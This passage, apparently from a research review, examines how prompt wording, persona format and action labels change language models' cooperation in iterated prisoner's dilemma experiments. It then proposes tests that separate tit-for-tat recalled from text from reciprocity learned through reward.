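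The exploitation result held with several prompts and partners, though the researchers adjusted the training settings between experiments. They tested only one small model, which could reply only with a single letter, so it's uncertain how well the method would work with larger models or in the spatial game.

### How much the wording matters

A language model's choices can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the payoffs. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They paired two copies of the same model and ran each condition 30 times, varying one feature of the prompt at a time:

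- The persona described a strategic player in plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table.
- The instructions presented the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms.
- The history of play appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

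| Feature varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullet list. Against four fixed strategies, the same change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 percentage points. Play between copies may have magnified the difference because each defection can provoke another. The effect was also larger between copies than against fixed strategies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

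The persona's format also affected exploitation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same game, reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round from an unconditional cooperator with the table persona than with the prose one. Against such a partner, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest difference possible, and the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and in practically none with the prose. A tester who had tried only one format would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model's general behaviour.

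Even the letters that stand for the two actions matter. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how often Gemma cooperated before any training on the game, using different pairs of letters:

| Letters for cooperate and defect | First round | After mutual cooperation | After cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| N and Y | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| I and X | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

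These pairs were chosen from 325 to produce different starting points, so the range isn't typical. But in two of the three rows, Gemma was much more likely to cooperate after its partner had defected, the opposite of tit-for-tat. A model can therefore be trained on text about tit-for-tat and still not play it.

### Recalled and learned reciprocity

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that reciprocates must have learned to do so from reward, unless its designer built the behaviour in. A language model may instead be applying what it learned from text about the game. Cross and colleagues' prompt makes this easy by naming the prisoner's dilemma, labelling green boxes "cooperate" and red boxes "defect", and giving the approximate payoffs. The agent still has to identify its partner's strategy and act on it. Its results with tit-for-tat are good evidence that it can, but not that the game's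 rewards taught it to reciprocate.

Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive learners come closer to testing that, because reward did change their weights. Gemma's earlier training led it to cooperate at a high rate at first when the letters were C and D, but training two copies together on the game's rewards led to mutual defection.

Three changes to the spatial game would help separate recall from learning. The first is to give the resources arbitrary names and change between episodes which one counts as cooperation, so that an agent can't infer the cooperative choice from the names.

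A second approach is to change the payoffs so that tit-for-tat becomes a poor strategy. The table shows two examples, with returns over 50 encounters at full commitment.

| T, R, P, S | Partner | Return from tit-for-tat | A better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 1, 0 | Tit-for-tat | 150 | Alternate between defecting and cooperating: 200 |
| 5, 3, 0, 1 | Always defects | 1 | Always cooperate: 50 |

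An agent that keeps playing tit-for-tat in these games is probably relying on recall. But if the prompt states the new payoffs, a model could calculate the better reply without learning from reward.

The third change is therefore to leave out the name of the game and the payoff matrix, so that the agent has to discover the consequences of its choices. The agent could still recognise the game from the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying them all by 7 disguises them without changing the incentives, whereas adding a constant would make frequent encounters more valuable. After the episode, the tester can ask the model what game it was playing and separately analyse the runs where it identifies the prisoner's dilemma.

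An agent that passes all three tests may have learned to reciprocate in context during the episode. To find out what training adds, the tester should run the same tests before and after training on the disguised game.

Each of these changes also alters the prompt, and wording alone can shift cooperation by more than 70 percentage points. If an agent cooperates less without the labels, it may have lost a cue for recalling tit-for-tat, or it may be reacting to the new wording. The tester needs several versions of both the labelled and the unlabelled prompt, and should attribute the drop to the labels only if cooperation differs clearly more between the two sets than within each set.
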